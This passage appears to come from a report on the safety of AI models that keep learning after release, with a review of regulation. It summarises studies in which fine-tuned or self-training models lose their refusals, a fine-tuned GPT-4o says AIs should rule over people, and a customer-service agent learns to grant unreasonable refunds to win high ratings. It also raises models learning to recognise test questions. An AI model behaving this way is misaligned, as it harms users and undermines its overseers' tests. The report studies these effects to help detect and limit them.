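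Sampling works far better for a problem that affects many copies. If the learning method has weakened one copy in ten, a random sample of 29 has a 95 percent chance of including a weakened one. Spot checks can therefore expose a faulty learning method, but they would probably miss a fault that came from one user's data. Central updates like Cursor's avoid this difficulty.

### Evidence that further training weakens safety

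Harmless training data can make a model less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models for one pass through ordinary collections of instructions and answers. To measure safety, they wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of requests whose answers received the worst grade.

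| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0 | 18.8 |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it forgets other skills, or that training it to be helpful may work against its tendency to refuse. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety, but extra passes through the data did not always add to it. In both models, safety consistently declined more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other topics.

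A narrow fault in the training data can have much broader effects, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AIs should rule over people, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so it depended on the apparent intention as well as the code. A model trained on programmers' reactions, like Composer, could learn from insecure code whenever users accept it.

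*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) came closer to continual learning by testing models that train on their own experience. Some of the models invented coding problems and learned by solving them. All became less safe, even though their training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. In two 7-billion-parameter models tested every ten steps over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. After training on tasks based on its own failures, an agent that operates a computer carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites. Several of the coding models started from base versions without the safety training of a commercial assistant, so a commercial assistant's safety might decline by a different amount.

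An agent's behaviour can also drift while its weights stay fixed. In a study by Shao and colleagues, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote down strategies from three rounds of programming tasks. With these notes in its context, it refused 54.4 percent of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4 percent.

In another experiment, a customer-service agent stored its experiences over 100 simulated rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs showed that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. The cause would have been much harder to find if the agent had learned by changing its weights.

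### How far these results apply to small updates

Fine-tuning is a larger intervention than a single learning step during use. One pass through Alpaca's roughly 50,000 examples in batches of 128 takes about 400 steps, and Qi and colleagues updated all of Llama's weights. TTT-E2E would take 400 steps over about 400,000 tokens and would change only some of the weights in a quarter of its blocks. But it learns from small batches, which did more damage in Qi and colleagues' tests. Its outer training loop prepares the starting weights for later updates, but only so that those updates improve text prediction. The published models had no safety training, so they can't be used to test whether the updates would erode it.

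*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on test-time training. When models took a few learning steps on the plain text of a request before answering, the share of harmful requests that they answered at least once in ten tries rose from 4 to 17 percent on average. The two largest models were almost unaffected. The main benchmark had only 50 requests, so each request accounts for two percentage points. The software restored the original weights after each answer, so the experiment does not show whether the damage builds up.

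There is evidence that updates have a moderate effect in smaller models when the operator discards them. If the operator keeps them, hundreds of small steps add up to something much like ordinary fine-tuning, so the older results apply more directly.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has provisions for AI systems that continue to learn after release. They apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or control certain medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy.

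*Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a hiring tool favoured graduates of one university, more of them would succeed simply because the tool had selected more of them. If it then learned from those results, its bias would grow stronger. The article also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

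Learning triggers a new assessment if it counts as a "substantial modification" under the Act. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the law then treats the result as a new system that needs a new conformity assessment.

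*Article 43*, as the European Commission presents it, makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that time. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the example of online learning within a permitted range of updates, with the expected performance shifts also defined in advance.

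A credit model could plausibly meet these conditions if its provider planned to retrain it every month on new loans, with a fixed list of inputs, a minimum accuracy and a maximum difference in error rates between groups. The provider of an assistant that learns continually from its user's activity can't list the changes in the same way. It could set limits on the results, such as a minimum refusal rate, but it is unclear whether this would count as determining the changes in advance.

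The legal analysis *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats continuous learning after release as a possible substantial modification. It also concludes that providers have to document whether a system keeps learning, whether this changes the behaviour of the copy in use, and how human oversight influences the learning. Nobody can determine whether a modification is substantial unless the provider defines which parts of the system's state may change while it runs.

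Providers also have some discretion in the first assessment, because they decide how broadly to describe the planned changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European regulation think tank CERRE, gives the example of a hiring tool that a company regularly retrains on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the tool's relative performance across demographic groups may change. A broad description in the first assessment could cover this change, while a narrow one could force the company to repeat the assessment.

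These rules do not fit general-purpose models well because, as CERRE points out, a general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment to compare later versions with. A separate set of rules covers general-purpose models, but *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds it unclear how much change creates a new model. It describes one proposal, by Hacker and Holweg, that would treat reinforcement learning from human feedback as a substantial change and minor fine-tuning as an insubstantial one. Under that proposal, Cursor's five-hour training loop could have produced four substantially modified versions of Composer a day.

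### When the EU rules apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

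The amendments left the definition of substantial modification and the exception for learning systems unchanged. The requirements that a conformity assessment checks are postponed, although Article 43 itself is not, so the exception will have little practical effect until those requirements apply.

Systems already on the market by then fall under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The regulation does not specify whether learning alone can count as a significant design change. A provider that releases a system in November 2027 might argue years later that the system's design has not changed, even though its weights have changed every night. In June 2026, CERRE was still waiting for the European Commission's guidelines on substantial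 modification.

### US rules for medical devices, banks and frontier models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar exception for medical devices. Congress authorised it in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for devices with AI in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how they will be made and tested, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan should also state whether changes happen automatically and whether every device receives the same change or each adapts to its hospital or patients.

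The FDA reviews such a plan before the manufacturer can use it. In the EU, providers in every Annex III area except biometrics assess their own systems without an outside body. A provider of a hiring or credit system can therefore both write the list of permitted changes and decide whether the system meets the requirements. For medical devices, the EU uses that sector's own procedures, which often involve outside assessors.

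A planned change to one system can cause problems in another, even if the change was well tested. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second system uses the risk score to set its alarm thresholds. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but it also changes the range of scores that the second receives. The second system may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it. A model that keeps learning while it supplies information to other AI agents could cause the same problem more often.

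According to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), existing US bank supervision guidance covers models that are updated in separate versions, but supervisors have no template for controlling changes in AI agents.

The main state laws on frontier AI have no special rule for models that keep learning after release. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach as amended. These laws could cover a model that has learned a great deal since release, but that depends largely on which earlier version the developer compares it with. A model that changes slightly every night may never differ much from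 the previous night's version, even if it ends up very different from the one described in the last report.

### Saved checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. If an updated model misbehaves, the operator can roll it back by loading an earlier checkpoint. This restores exactly the weights the developer tested, which retraining does not guarantee.

Attempts to repair weakened models have been only partly successful. Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, which raised its rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's rate of harmful answers was 5.5 percent before fine-tuning and 31.8 percent after fine-tuning without the refusals. It was 19.7 percent with 500 refusals added and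 22.1 percent with 1,000.

Checkpoints also help investigators find the cause of a problem. If a copy has learned every night for a year and one update made it unsafe from then on, an investigator can test the middle checkpoint, rule out the half of the year that can't contain the change, and repeat. Nine tests are enough to find the update among 365. This method would work for a sudden change like the customer-service agent's. A gradual decline has no single faulty update, so the developer has to decide in advance how much deterioration is acceptable.

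Storage could be a problem for private copies. If each has 1.4 gigabytes of changing weights, as in the largest TTT-E2E model, nightly checkpoints of 100,000 copies would take up 4.2 petabytes in a month. An operator could save checkpoints less often.

Rollback removes useful learning along with the fault, and training again on the same data may bring the fault back. A rollback also has to include notes and any saved recurrent state. Restoring only the weights of the customer-service agent would have had no effect, because they had not changed. A rollback also can't undo what the model has already done, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

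### Limits on what may change

A developer can reduce the need for rollback by restricting what the model learns. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that freezing the lower layers largely prevents the kind of forgetting in which a model keeps its knowledge but stops applying it properly. Freezing layers may not be enough to protect safety training. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's internal activations can shift in harmful ways even under limits on its weights, so it proposes a method that constrains both.

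Another approach is to filter the training data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that training on examples with large gradients speeds up a model's return to its behaviour before safety training, while training on examples with moderate gradients taught new tasks with little loss of safety. Selecting the moderate-gradient examples increased computation by 51 percent. The method would also conflict with designs such as Titans, whose memory is meant to change most when its error is largest.

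The strictest limit is to freeze the model and allow changes only in the software around it. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* proposes this for agents that handle credit applications. The company tests and records each change as a new version, so an examiner can see what changed and when. This design also needs repeated safety tests, because in the experiments with stored strategies, notes alone made an agent much less likely to refuse. Telling that agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4 percent.

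### Repeated testing

Repeated tests have to separate drift from chance. Suppose a company sends a model 330 fresh requests each night, and the model gives harmful answers to 5.5 percent of them on average. Two runs of the unchanged model will often differ by one or two percentage points. If learning raises the true rate by half a point a night, comparing each night with the previous one will usually fail to detect the increase, even though the rate reaches 20.5 percent after 30 nights. The company should therefore compare each version with the one it originally approved as well as with the previous one.

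*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how to measure how much drift a test can detect. The researchers compared two samples from the same model to measure the noise. They then fine-tuned two models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all to produce drift of known strength. The change was concentrated in particular aspects of behaviour, so a single overall score would have missed it. Qi and colleagues' uneven results across topics are another reason to report each category separately.

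A model that learns from every conversation may learn to recognise the test questions, so an operator should run the tests on a temporary copy and then delete the copy.

Full tests take too long to run after every small update, but an automatic check could select the updates that need closer testing. Antonelli and colleagues tested a check that uses a private set of harmful answers to measure whether an update makes the model more likely to produce them. It worked well against their basic attacks, but they doubt it would be enough on its own against attackers who adapt to it.

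They also want evaluators to test how well a model's safety behaviour persists as the model updates itself. A developer could do this before release by letting many copies learn from a simulated year of varied use, then running the safety tests on each one. The results could support a plan for permitted changes under the EU or FDA rules. But the simulation might leave out unusual users whose data causes problems, so the developer would still need to test copies in actual use.
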